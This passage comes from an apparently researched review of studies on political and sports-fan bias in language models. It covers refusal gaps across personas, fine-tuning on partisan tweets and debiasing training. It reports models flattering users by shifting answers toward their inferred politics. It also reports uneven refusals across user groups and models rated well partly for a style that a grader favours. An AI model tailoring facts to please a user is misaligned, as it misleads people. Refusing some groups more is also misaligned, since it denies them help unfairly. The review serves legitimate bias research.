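Chance is a better explanation. ChatGPT wrote each team's five introductions as a set, and the sets differed in more than the team. To measure this variation, the researchers compared two sets for Black personas and two for White personas. The paired sets produced significantly different refusal rates for restricted information, but not for political requests. The 5% gap for restricted information could therefore easily come from the particular introductions ChatGPT wrote. The 7% and 10% gaps for political requests are harder to dismiss, although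 the check covered only two pairs of sets and the paper reports no significance test for differences between teams. One of the 32 teams also had to come top. The same team came top in all three categories, which is more striking, but all three results used the same five introductions, so one odd introduction could have raised every figure.

The remaining possibility is that ChatGPT reacted to something it associated with the team's name, city or fans, and Li and colleagues leave this open. They have some evidence that the city alone doesn't explain the refusals. Los Angeles and New York each have two NFL teams. The Rams' fans are more Republican than the Chargers' (47% against 41% of those who identify with a party), and the Jets' fans slightly more than the Giants' (40% against 38%). Ranking the teams by ChatGPT's refusals puts both pairs in the correct political order, which would happen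 by chance one time in four.

Swapping the label within many different biographies would have separated these explanations much better. Adding fans of a basketball team from the same city would help separate the effect of the city from that of the club.

These results describe a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Refusals also depend heavily on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that models given persona prompts wrongly refused 14.7% of the time when judging whether text was offensive, but only 1.4% of the time on a test of logical inference. A gap in refusal rates between two groups of fans may therefore appear on one set of requests but not on another.

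### A Republican questioner and a Democratic one

Researchers who say that language models lean left have usually given a model a political questionnaire and scored its answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined whether those scores depend on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

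They mainly used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to the real answers of Democrats or of Republicans. They measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. The models answered first with no introduction, and then after an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

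In a follow-up with the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers also asked each model which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Who is asking | Model's answer closer to Democrats (range over six models) | Model says the asker wants the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

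Telling the model that the user was a Republican lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, while telling it the user was a Democrat raised the share by only 10 to 17. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the Republican effect was 8 times as large when measured by Wasserstein distance, but this ratio is unstable because the Democratic effect is so close to zero. A second analysis gave a ratio of about 13 to 1. When they averaged four runs, telling the model the user was a Democrat did not bring its answers any closer to Democrats'.

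As with Dong and colleagues' party personas, much of the difference arises because the models already sided with Democrats on 70–77% of questions, leaving less room to move further in that direction. Relative to the room available, the effects of the two introductions on these shares overlap considerably. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that there is a ceiling effect. They add that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for a Republican (a correlation of 0.80), and argue that a model with firm left-wing commitments would have resisted the shift. But if every model simply ended up at a similar conservative position, those that started further left would have had further to go. With six models, a correlation of 0.80 also falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

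Alternatively, the models may have taken "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, which would make it a persona prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains part of the shift at most. Their best evidence is a milder introduction, in which the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That claim can hardly be an instruction to adopt a view, but it still produced a smaller shift to the right. A further test could have the user say "I'm a Republican, but I want your opinion and not mine."

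### What happens to the claim that models lean left

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the standard questionnaire is not neutral. When they asked the models to describe the person asking, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, usually because of the multiple-choice format. They argue that the models lean left partly because they adapt their answers to an academic who seems to want left-wing answers.

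The first half of that conclusion is well supported. All six models' answers to the survey questions moved to the Republican side of the midpoint when the user identified as conservative, so a score from one prompt doesn't predict what a model will tell such a user.

The second half is less well supported. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the default asker at 3.9, almost exactly in the middle, so it would be odd if they were flattering a left-wing academic. The 75% figure could also arise if the models named the answer they were about to give themselves as the one the asker expected. They gave both answers in the same reply, so the expectation and the opinion may have a common cause.

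The researchers also tried nonpolitical introductions, presenting the asker as "an ordinary American answering a survey", a student doing civics homework, or a retiree who had received a survey by post. If the answers leaned left mainly to suit academics, the lean should have shrunk a lot for the retiree. On the 30 most partisan questions, the retiree and ordinary American introductions moved the answers away from Democrats by about 0.03 in Wasserstein distance, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican introduction. The student introduction made almost no difference.

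So the models still lean left when users reveal no politics. This lean doesn't come from a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. All six models also took the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz in which agreement counts as right-wing for 36 statements and left-wing for 20. A model that agreed with everything would score on the right, but all six scored on the left. The study does show, however, that such a score isn't fixed and won't be the same for every user.

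### Opinions, labels and stored information

Few people begin a conversation by naming their party, but they do express opinions, and some chatbots store what users tell them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT 4o opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination without naming a party. They either entered the opinions as custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation, or chatted until its memory feature saved them. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations.

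Some of the answers differed sharply. When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended church programmes and secure borders to the user whose custom instructions contained Republican opinions, and universal education and renewable energy to the user whose instructions contained Democratic ones. But the researchers asked most questions only once per condition, so chance may account for some of the differences. When they repeated two questions about recent events, ChatGPT chose mostly different news stories even for the same user.

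Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how many words the answers shared. The answers for a user with no stored opinions overlapped more with the Democratic user's (0.31 to 0.32) than with the Republican's (0.25 to 0.26). The researchers connect this difference with earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left. However, word overlap is a poor measure of political leaning, because the answers for two versions of the Republican user, one with custom instructions and one with memory, had an overlap of 0.23, slightly less than the 0.24 between the answers for Republican and Democratic users.

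Researchers tried to fill ChatGPT's memory with the views of a Democratic and a Republican user. ChatGPT saved the Democratic user's support for diversity programmes after one message. It answered the Republican user's opposition with counterarguments and had not saved it after 20 messages. It did so only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember. They used only one account for each persona, so the difference may be a quirk. If it is typical, Republican users would have to work harder than Democratic users to get the same personalization.

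Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, collected far more data. From July to November 2024, they put 573 election questions to 12 models on most days, each in 22 versions, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". A program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers compared the lists u and v of two answers by their cosine distance:

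distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two answers whose lists point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and two unrelated answers have a distance of about 1. For the offline models compared, the distance between answers to users with different stated identities was on average at least roughly 0.08. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied most with the user's identity and GPT-4's generally varied least, while GPT-4o's varied more with a stated party than with any other identity. Some of this variation is noise, since the answers also changed from day to day even with the randomness setting at zero and no internet access.

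Cosine distance measures how much two answers differ but not which side either favours. In one example from the data, a self-described Democrat asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the healthcare debate, and the answer outlined both parties' positions. When a Republican asked, the answer concentrated on Republican priorities, such as less government involvement and more consumer choice. Neither answer was false, but the second covered mostly one side of the debate the user had asked about.

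A model can respond differently to a user's political group than to the user's stated opinions. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on invented news items for a user. The prompt could include a profile of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, or both. Three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Given only the profile, all 13 models moved towards the position associated with the group. Kimi-K2.5's comments for right-wing and left-wing groups differed by 15.8 points, but the model moved slightly against stated opinions. Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of 4.6 points for groups and 10.3 for opinions. Across the 13 models, sensitivity to groups and sensitivity to opinions had a correlation of −0.76, so a test that used only profiles could rank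 the models in nearly the reverse order of a test that used only opinions.

The prompt may have encouraged the shift towards the group. It told the model that it was writing for a user with this background and must not mention the background in its reply, which is close to asking it to tailor the reply without saying so.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found the same pattern in British and Australian as well as American politics. When users stated an ideology, left or right, the models' answers moved towards it. Ideology had more effect than race, gender, age or education. Changing the user's wording, for example between "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of question pairs for models that anyone can download and in 4.2% for closed commercial ones.

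### Abortion and pineapple on pizza

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports the most realistic test of recent models. In 7,500 scripted conversations, users revealed their views over several turns of small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The study counted an answer that set out both sides without choosing one as a refusal, a much broader definition than the Chargers study used.

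GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. Its average was 8.40 for strongly liberal users, 6.79 for users who revealed nothing and 4.82 for strongly conservative users. Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else, though the opinions it gave those conservatives were sometimes liberal. Grok 4.3 seldom took a position. When it did, its averages ranged from about 4 for strong liberals to about 0 for strong conservatives.

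All six systems in the study readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics reflects policy rather than inability. The pizza result does show that they are able to agree, but not whether a developer chose the restraint or it emerged from training. Of these experiments, the pizza test is also the closest to fandom, since it concerns a harmless preference with two loyal camps. No one seems to have tested whether a chatbot agrees as readily with each club's supporters about whose goalkeeper is better or whether the referee was right.

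### When adapting is a service

A Celtic fan who asks for a preview of Saturday's match against Rangers probably wants it to be mostly about Celtic, and a Rangers fan probably wants the reverse. Giving each of them what they want treats them equally. But if both ask whether a penalty was correctly awarded, the same laws of the game apply, and a model that tells each fan what they hope to hear misleads at least one of them.

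A model can reasonably explain a tax plan to a conservative by starting with the concerns conservatives tend to have, but it should not give them a different estimate of what the plan costs. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu similarly suggest that developers could allow personalization in tasks where precision and neutrality do not matter and switch it off when a user wants information. The healthcare answers fall between changing the framing and changing the facts, because emphasis can mislead a reader even if every sentence is true. Cen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between responding to the user and staying neutral about an election.

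The Chargers result is easier to classify, because a user who mentions a football team and then asks about something else has not asked for different treatment and gains nothing useful from it. However, it isn't clear which fans were worse off. Li and colleagues point out that guardrails also protect people, so a user whom ChatGPT seldom refuses may be more likely to receive something harmful.

A model that adapts to a user's group label can also ignore what the user has said. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, some users belonged to a group called Committed Conservatives but expressed a left-leaning opinion. Two models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, moved almost 7 points to the right in response. The inference about the group may be accurate on average, but these users had just told the models that it did not apply to them, so the models had little reason to rely on it.

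Even when adaptation is deliberate, it is not obvious what would count as adapting equally. GPT-5.5 moved about 1.6 points from its usual position on abortion for strong liberals and about 2 points for strong conservatives, so it was at least as accommodating to conservatives if measured by distance. But liberals still got a clear endorsement of their view, while conservatives got a compromise. A developer could equalize the distances or the endpoints, but with a default of 6.79, doing both would require changing the default or giving everyone the same answer.

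A model could score 99% on the mirror-image tests and still tell Democrats and Republicans different things once it had learned their politics, because Anthropic's paired prompts do not identify the user. Users would struggle to notice, since each sees only their own conversation. Timoneda found that neither OpenAI's published rules for its models nor Anthropic's 2025 account of even-handedness states how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

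## What partisan and sports training data do to a model

Further training changes a model itself, whereas a prompt affects its output for only one conversation. Training experiments can therefore test whether text written by members of a group makes a model favour that group, and whether different training can undo the effect. Nearly all of this work concerns American politics, though one researcher trained a model to prefer particular sports teams.

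### Training on partisan tweets

Hu and colleagues took 12 small models from three families (GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) and trained them further on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The models went through the tweets once, learning only to predict the next token. The researchers then repeated the completion test with "We are" and "They are". These are the odds ratios for all the models together:

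| | Solidarity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on tweets | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| After training on tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |

Before the training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "We are" than for "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher for "They are" than for "We are". After the training, these figures were 361% and 550%. If 10% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative, an odds ratio of 1.83 means that about 17% of its "They are" sentences are negative, and an odds ratio of 6.50 means about 42%. The paper describes the models as "roughly five times more hostile", which matches neither the 3.6-fold rise in the odds ratio for negative sentences nor the 6.6-fold rise in its excess over 1.

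The models' solidarity score rose after training on the tweets, even though they wrote fewer positive sentences about "us". Their positive sentences about "them" declined much more sharply, which raised the ratio between the two.

Training on partisan tweets also changed whom the sentences were about. Before that training, a model's "they" could be almost anyone or anything. After training on Republican tweets, the smallest GPT-2 wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and after training on Democratic ones it wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters". The models had learned who "they" usually are in partisan tweets, as well as what partisans think of them, so some of the increase in hostility comes from a change of subject, as it does with partisan personas.

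Training the same models on nonpartisan tweets would help show how much of the effect comes from partisanship and how much from Twitter's generally irritable tone.

### Removing the praise and the attacks

Hu and colleagues then tested which sentences in the tweets were responsible. They used a standard word list to find every sentence containing a word like "we" or "they", and a dictionary-based program, VADER, to label those sentences positive or negative. They then trained the smallest GPT-2 seven times on each party's tweets. One run used all the data, and the other six removed half or all of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both.

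With all the data, solidarity and hostility rose steeply, and they rose more with Republican tweets than with Democratic ones. The experiment does not show why. The people who wrote the two sets of tweets may have differed in more than party, and politicians, at least, attack more when their party is out of power. Removing half of the sentences made little difference. Removing all the praise of "us", or all the attacks on "them", lowered both scores further. Removing both brought the scores down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, with solidarity close to 1.

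This is the best evidence so far that a model's us-and-them bias depends on its training text. The remaining data were still partisan tweets, so neither Twitter's style nor political subject matter was enough to raise the scores. The researchers also used different programs to filter the tweets and to score the results, so they are less likely to have merely removed whatever the scoring program would flag. But none of the seven versions removed the same number of sentences at random, so part of the drop could come from having less partisan text to learn from.

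A more serious problem is that the filter and the test both rely on pronouns. A tweet such as "Democrats are destroying this country" contains neither "we" nor "they" and would have stayed in the training data. A model trained on it could pass the test when prompted with "They are" and still write something vicious after "Democrats are". Adding a few prompts that named the parties would have shown whether the model was still hostile toward them.

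The filtered model's text also seems to have become blander. In an earlier version of the paper, Hu and colleagues report that removing the praise pushed sentences about "us" towards neutral, and that removing both kinds of sentence eliminated GPT-2's general positivity. Solidarity can reach 1 because a model praises both groups or because it praises neither, and the filtered model was closer to praising neither. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of filtering also makes the training data a less faithful record of what people think.

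A developer could try to avoid the problem by leaving social media out of the training data. Prama and colleagues think its absence explains the low bias scores of the small open model OLMoE, but nobody varied the model's data, so the evidence is only correlational. A weak model may also score low because it writes vague sentences. Hu and colleagues had earlier tested OLMo-7B, a related model with public training data, and found a hostility odds ratio of 3.01, well above the average of 2.15, but the two studies scored hostility too differently for a direct comparison. A proper test would train two copies of one model, with social media in only one copy's data.

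Prama and colleagues' description of the OLMoE results also contradicts their table. They write that a slight liberal bias persists, but the conservative persona has the highest scores for both solidarity (41.5, against 20.0 for the liberal persona) and hostility (22.1, against 20.1). The liberal persona's solidarity score is identical to the default score to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

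### A model with a favourite team

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) comes closest to a sporting version of these experiments. Terry trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every training example was the question "What's your favorite sports team?" followed by a team's name. One version was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Well-known colleges had separate examples for their football, basketball and baseball teams.

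Americans associate the coasts with liberal politics and the South with conservative politics. Terry predicted that the models would pick up these associations, making the coastal version more liberal and the Southern version more conservative. Terry tested this with nine preregistered questions, such as "how much do you support gay marriage?" The models answered with a number from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely answers instead of a single reply.

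The prediction failed. Both versions moved away from the original model on many questions, but usually in similar ways. Both became more supportive of abortion and of the Second Amendment, which protects gun rights. The original model gave gay marriage a 9 almost every time, while the new versions occasionally gave it a 1. The original gave ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, a 5, while the new versions often gave it a 0. Overall, neither version leaned clearly liberal or conservative.

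One explanation Terry suggests is that the models had simply learned to express opinions. The original model usually began its explanations by denying that it had personal opinions, while the training data consisted entirely of confident preferences. Another is that the training damaged the models. When Terry asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings, some defended them, but one answer justified a 1 for gay marriage by calling marriage equality a basic human right, and another retracted the number. The coastal version explained a 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

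The form of the data may have contributed to the results, because a model that sees one question with almost a hundred different answers learns to spread its probability over many answers. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, and the new versions were much less certain. The two datasets may also have been less distinct than their names make them sound. South Carolina, Florida and Texas are both coastal and Southern, and the paper does not specify how it divided such states.

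Terry compared the new versions only with the original model, and that comparison cannot separate these explanations. The most useful addition would be a control with neutral preferences, such as a third version trained on about a hundred answers to "What's your favorite color?". If its political ratings changed in the same way, the cause would be learning to state preferences, or general damage, not sport. If its ratings didn't change, something about sport would matter. A fourth version, trained on teams from every region, would then help show whether the region mattered too. Terry would also need to train each version several times, because small differences between single runs could be due to chance.

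*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) used some better controls and did find shifts in the expected directions. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers about harmless subjects. One pair of datasets used the same 100 questions about music, answered in one by a conservative, working-class country fan and in the other by a progressive listener who preferred pop, indie and hip-hop. On unrelated subjects, the model trained on the country fan's answers moved to the right, and the model trained on the progressive listener's answers moved to the left. When the researchers asked open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", 51% of the country-fan model's answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's.

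Graham and colleagues checked for general damage by including questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. In a parallel experiment with economics, the answers to those questions barely changed. They also trained a version on balanced economics answers, and it too ended up to the right of the original. Comparing only against the original model would have exaggerated the effect of the right-wing data and understated that of the left-wing data, a kind of mistake that Terry's design cannot rule out.

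The music answers contained much more information about the speaker because they were conversational replies in the voice of a particular sort of person, while Terry's sports answers were bare names like "Clemson football". That may be why only the music data produced coherent politics, although the two studies also used different models. To test this, a researcher could rewrite Terry's answers as a lifelong fan would give them, with memories of the stadium and the people there.

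The training data in both experiments has a favourite but no opponent, so neither experiment is about rivalry. A true sporting counterpart to the tweet experiment would train one model on an NFL team's game threads and another on its rival's. No one seems to have published such a test. The result might differ from the political one, because fans in those threads complain about their own team so much that the training could lower solidarity.

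### Neutralized judgements

If partisan text can increase bias, text written to be neutral might reduce it. Prama and colleagues tested this with a method they call ION, for Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization:

1. Language models wrote sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" with no assigned identity, as a liberal and as a conservative. GPT-4.1 scored the sentences for bias, and the researchers kept 3,000 with high scores.
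2. GPT-4.1 judged whether each sentence was moral or immoral and gave reasons. It then produced a neutral version of the judgement that took several perspectives into account.
3. The researchers trained three models (a 7-billion-parameter Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2) to respond to each sentence with the neutral judgement.
4. They trained the models again with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more probable and a rejected answer less so. Here the neutral judgement was the preferred answer and the biased one was the rejected answer.

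The table gives the hostility scores before and after, on the same scale from 0 to 100 as in the persona experiments:

| Model | No identity | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 75.4 → 18.4 | 95.2 → 35.1 | 95.6 → 35.5 |
| GPT-2 | 65.7 → 24.7 | 72.3 → 32.1 | 70.1 → 32.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 56.7 → 27.3 | 67.5 → 32.9 | 85.7 → 29.9 |

The solidarity scores fell by similar proportions. Showing the models one to three examples in the prompt, without any training, had much less effect.

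Prama and colleagues state in their abstract that ION reduced "sentiment divergence" by up to 69%, but the reductions in their full table range from 51% to 76%, the largest being for the Llama model's hostility with no identity. The 69% figure is the fall in solidarity for GPT-2 and Gemma-2, also with no identity. Solidarity is a bias score given by GPT-4.1, not a difference in sentiment. They measured sentiment separately, with their word-happiness dictionary, and found that the gap between "us" and "them" fell from 0.47 to 0.05, or 89%. But they also report a gap of 0.47 for the five newer models in their main experiment, and they did not use ION on most of those, so the before and after figures may come from different models.

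ION removed much of the partisan asymmetry. Before ION, Gemma-2's conservative persona was 18 points more hostile than its liberal one, and afterwards it was 3 points less hostile. The personas' language still partly reflected their politics. The liberal one used words like "justice" and "equality" more often, and the conservative one used words like "tradition" and "values" more often.

Some of the improvement looks like blandness, though. After the training, the words that appeared only in sentences about "us" included "family-owned", "services" and "announce", which sound like the language of a company newsletter. Those found only in sentences about "them" included "cute" and "popular". Bland sentences score well because a sentence with no group feeling gets a low score for both solidarity and hostility. The fall in solidarity may not be an improvement either. Brewer argued that people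 can be fond of their own group without disliking another, but ION trains models to express less of both feelings.

GPT-4.1 rated the original sentences, wrote the biased and neutral judgements, and rated the results, so the models may partly have learned to write in a style that GPT-4.1 rates as neutral. The researchers could have tested this by using another model as the final judge. They could also have trained a comparison model on 3,000 calm judgements about sentences with no groups in them. If that model's scores fell as far, the calm tone would explain the drop, rather than the balancing of perspectives. Testing for damage to other abilities would also be useful, since *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) reports that the internal pathways involved in us-and-them bias also support general language ability.

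### Rewarding balance and helpfulness together

Phan and colleagues, whose test of unequal framing appears above, designed Political Consistency Training, a method that directly penalizes blandness. They applied it to Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

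The topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. The researchers instructed a language model to exclude sporting controversies, and it kept about 500 topics with a clear left and right side in American or Western politics. They then created two kinds of prompt, 500 of each.

The first kind asked the model to argue a case, as in "Tell me how bad [a policy] is", with versions for and against each side. The reward depended only on how helpful the answer was. The second kind was open, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge placed the new answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the first) to 5 (as right-wing as the second), and also rated its helpfulness. The reward was

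reward = balance × helpfulness

An answer scores 4 points for balance if it is at the midpoint, 2 if it is one step away and 1 if it is at either end. It scores 3 points for helpfulness if it is substantive, 1 if it is noncommittal and 0 if it is broken. Multiplying the two scores gives a balanced, substantive answer 12 points. A balanced but noncommittal answer gets 4, less than the 6 for a substantive answer with a mild slant, so a model trained this way cannot do well by being vague.

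Both rewards score each answer separately. Despite the method's name, neither compares a left-wing answer with its right-wing counterpart, so any consistency between the two sides has to come from the separate scores.

The results, with GPT-5.5 as the grader, were large:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent framing | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handed on Anthropic's Paired Prompts | 82% | 98% |
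| Refusals on Paired Prompts | 4% | 0% |

The trained model beat every larger commercial model in the study on the first three measures. Of the newer commercial models, Grok 4.1 Fast did best on framing (47.4%) and helpfulness (87.6%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on Paired Prompts (91%). An older model, Claude 3 Opus, scored slightly higher than Grok on framing (48.6%) but only 24.4% on helpfulness. Three other graders also ranked the trained model first on framing and helpfulness, although DeepSeek V4 Pro gave it only 45.2% on framing.

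The helpfulness result partly reflects training on similar prompts. One of the five test wordings, "Tell me how good [a subject] is", has the same form as the training prompts, and another only adds "Don't hold back!". The 98% on Anthropic's pairs is more convincing because those requests are worded quite differently and include tasks, such as stories and essays, that the training did not cover.

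Of the three remedies, this one most plausibly reduced an asymmetry without making the text blander, because framing and helpfulness improved together. The model also volunteered opposing views slightly more often (in 43% of answers, up from 39%), so it did not become more helpful by dropping every caveat. Adding Anthropic's even-handedness instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, improved its framing but made it less helpful.

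The training also affected how the model valued people in different political groups. In a separate test, the model chose between outcomes affecting different numbers of people. The researchers used these choices to calculate how many members of each group the model treated as equivalent to one political moderate, so a value of 1 would mean equal treatment. The test covered 14 political orientations, including progressive, conservative, communist and fascist. The typical group's value differed from 1 by a factor of about 28 before the training and about 5 afterwards. That is still a very large gap if it reflects how the model would act, but choices between hypothetical outcomes are weak evidence of that.

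The method treats the midpoint between Gemini's two slanted answers as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if one answer is more slanted than the other, the model will learn a skewed midpoint. Even when the answers are equally slanted, the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing account is not always accurate. The reward has no separate term for accuracy, so training could push a model towards false balance on questions where the evidence clearly favours one side. The judge's instructions mention false balance, but the researchers do not test whether training made the model's answers more or less accurate.

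### Labelling the slant in the training data

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) assumed that a developer has only slanted data. They labelled the slant instead of removing it, so that the model could learn to connect the slant with the label.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote thousands of answers to political requests in the voices of four editors, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Progressive editors gave strong answers to progressive requests and weak answers to conservative ones, and conservative editors did the opposite. The researchers then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these answers: one with no descriptions of the editors, one with the correct description attached to every request, and one with the descriptions shuffled at random. In the final test, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator who treats all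 perspectives with equal rigour, a description that had not appeared in training.

The researchers used Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, and repeated the training five times:

| Version | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Slanted data, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted data, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted data, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

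Correct labels raised the score by 15 points compared with no labels. The shuffled version rules out that any extra text in the prompt would have helped. Training on slanted data had made the model considerably less even-handed, lowering its score by about 32 points, and the labels recovered a little under half of that loss. The method can therefore limit the damage when slanted data is unavoidable, but a developer who can leave such data out should do so.

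The version with correct labels refused least and hedged more evenly across the two sides than the other trained versions, so the gain does not come from bland answers. Harris and colleagues caution that the exact figures may be somewhat off because a Claude model graded versions trained on another Claude model's writing.

It is less clear what kind of bias the labels reduced. The data slanted both ways, so the model trained without labels may have become erratic rather than partisan, and the even-handedness score does not distinguish between the two.

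The labels also don't remove the slant from the model. When the researchers replaced the unbiased label with a partisan one, the answers became less even-handed again. A company that controls the prompt could keep the unbiased label in place, but anyone who downloads the trained version of an open model like Llama can write the label themselves.

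## Changing the model's internal representations of "us" and "them"

Researchers can also change a model's internal representations while it processes a text, without changing the prompt or the training. These representations are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, one list for every token at each layer, and the model computes each layer's lists from those of the layer before. If a researcher alters some of the numbers, the remaining layers continue from the altered version, and the output may change. Like swapping labels in the prompt, this produces a counterfactual.

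Changing a model's internal representations is useful for studying properties that a researcher cannot change by swapping a word in the text. Replacing "Labour" with "Conservative" changes one word, but making a tweet warmer means rewriting it, which may also change its length, subject and vocabulary. However, a representation is a list of numbers, so nobody can read the altered version to check that only the intended property changed.

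### Making a tweet warmer without rewording it

After training on labelled tweets, the small model BERTweet could often tell whether a member of Congress was mentioning a party colleague or an opponent. In their follow-up study, Govindarajan and colleagues tested whether the model used two features to do this: the writer's warmth towards the person mentioned and how detailed the tweet was. If the model had learned something like linguistic intergroup bias, it would combine the two. A warm tweet would suggest a colleague if it was vague and an opponent if it was detailed, and a cold tweet would suggest the reverse.

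Annotators marked a tweet as warm if the writer seemed to like the person or approve of what they had done, and as cold otherwise, so the cold tweets included neutral ones. A program scored each tweet's detail from 1 to 5. Warm tweets were slightly more likely to be about colleagues (a correlation of 0.2), while detail had almost no relation to party (−0.07). Neither correlation tests the predicted combination, which would require comparing the detail of warm tweets about colleagues with that of warm tweets about opponents.

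To change the model's representation of warmth, the researchers first had to find it. They used iterative nullspace projection, a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, which works like this:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell warm tweets from cold ones using the model's lists of numbers. The classifier amounts to a direction: the further a list lies along it, the warmer the tweet.
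2. Set every list's position along that direction to zero, so that the classifier can only guess.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains. It will usually find another direction that partly predicts warmth, so remove that one too.
4. Repeat for as many rounds as needed, and keep all the directions.

Removing these directions erases the property. A second method, AlterRep, from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, changes the property instead. It splits a token's list h into two parts:

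h = r + Σ cᵢwᵢ

Each wᵢ is one of the warmth directions, cᵢ is the token's position along it, and r is everything else. AlterRep leaves r alone and gives all the positions the same sign:

Warmer version = r + α Σ |cᵢ|wᵢ

Colder version = r − α Σ |cᵢ|wᵢ

The number α sets the strength of the change. Suppose a token lies at −3 on a warmth direction, where negative values are cold. Setting α = 1 moves it to +3. Govindarajan and colleagues used α = 4, which moves it to +12. A token that started at +3 also moves to +12.

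Interventions like this can show whether a model uses a property, while detecting the property in its representations cannot. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues found that every layer of the language model BERT contained information about whether a word was inside a relative clause. But when they used AlterRep to change that information, only changes to the middle layers affected BERT's choice between "is" and "are" in the way English grammar would predict.

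### What warmth and detail did to the answers

Govindarajan and colleagues altered the model's representations of a random 30% of the tokens in each test tweet, at the eleventh of its twelve layers. When they pushed these representations towards warmth, using the directions from 32 rounds, the model labelled almost every tweet in-group. Pushing towards coldness had the opposite effect but took more rounds, perhaps because three-quarters of the tweets were warm to begin with.

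Warmth does affect the model's answer, but it moved detailed tweets towards the in-group label just as it did vague ones, which linguistic intergroup bias would not predict. The model seems to partly share the association made by the two human judges, who took friendly tweets to be about colleagues.

Pushing the tweets towards more detail had no more effect than random changes. After 48 rounds of pushing them towards less detail, the model labelled all of them in-group, even the cold ones, although the hypothesis predicted that cold, vague tweets would move towards the out-group label. Govindarajan and colleagues call the evidence on detail inconclusive and suggest that the intervention may have damaged the model.

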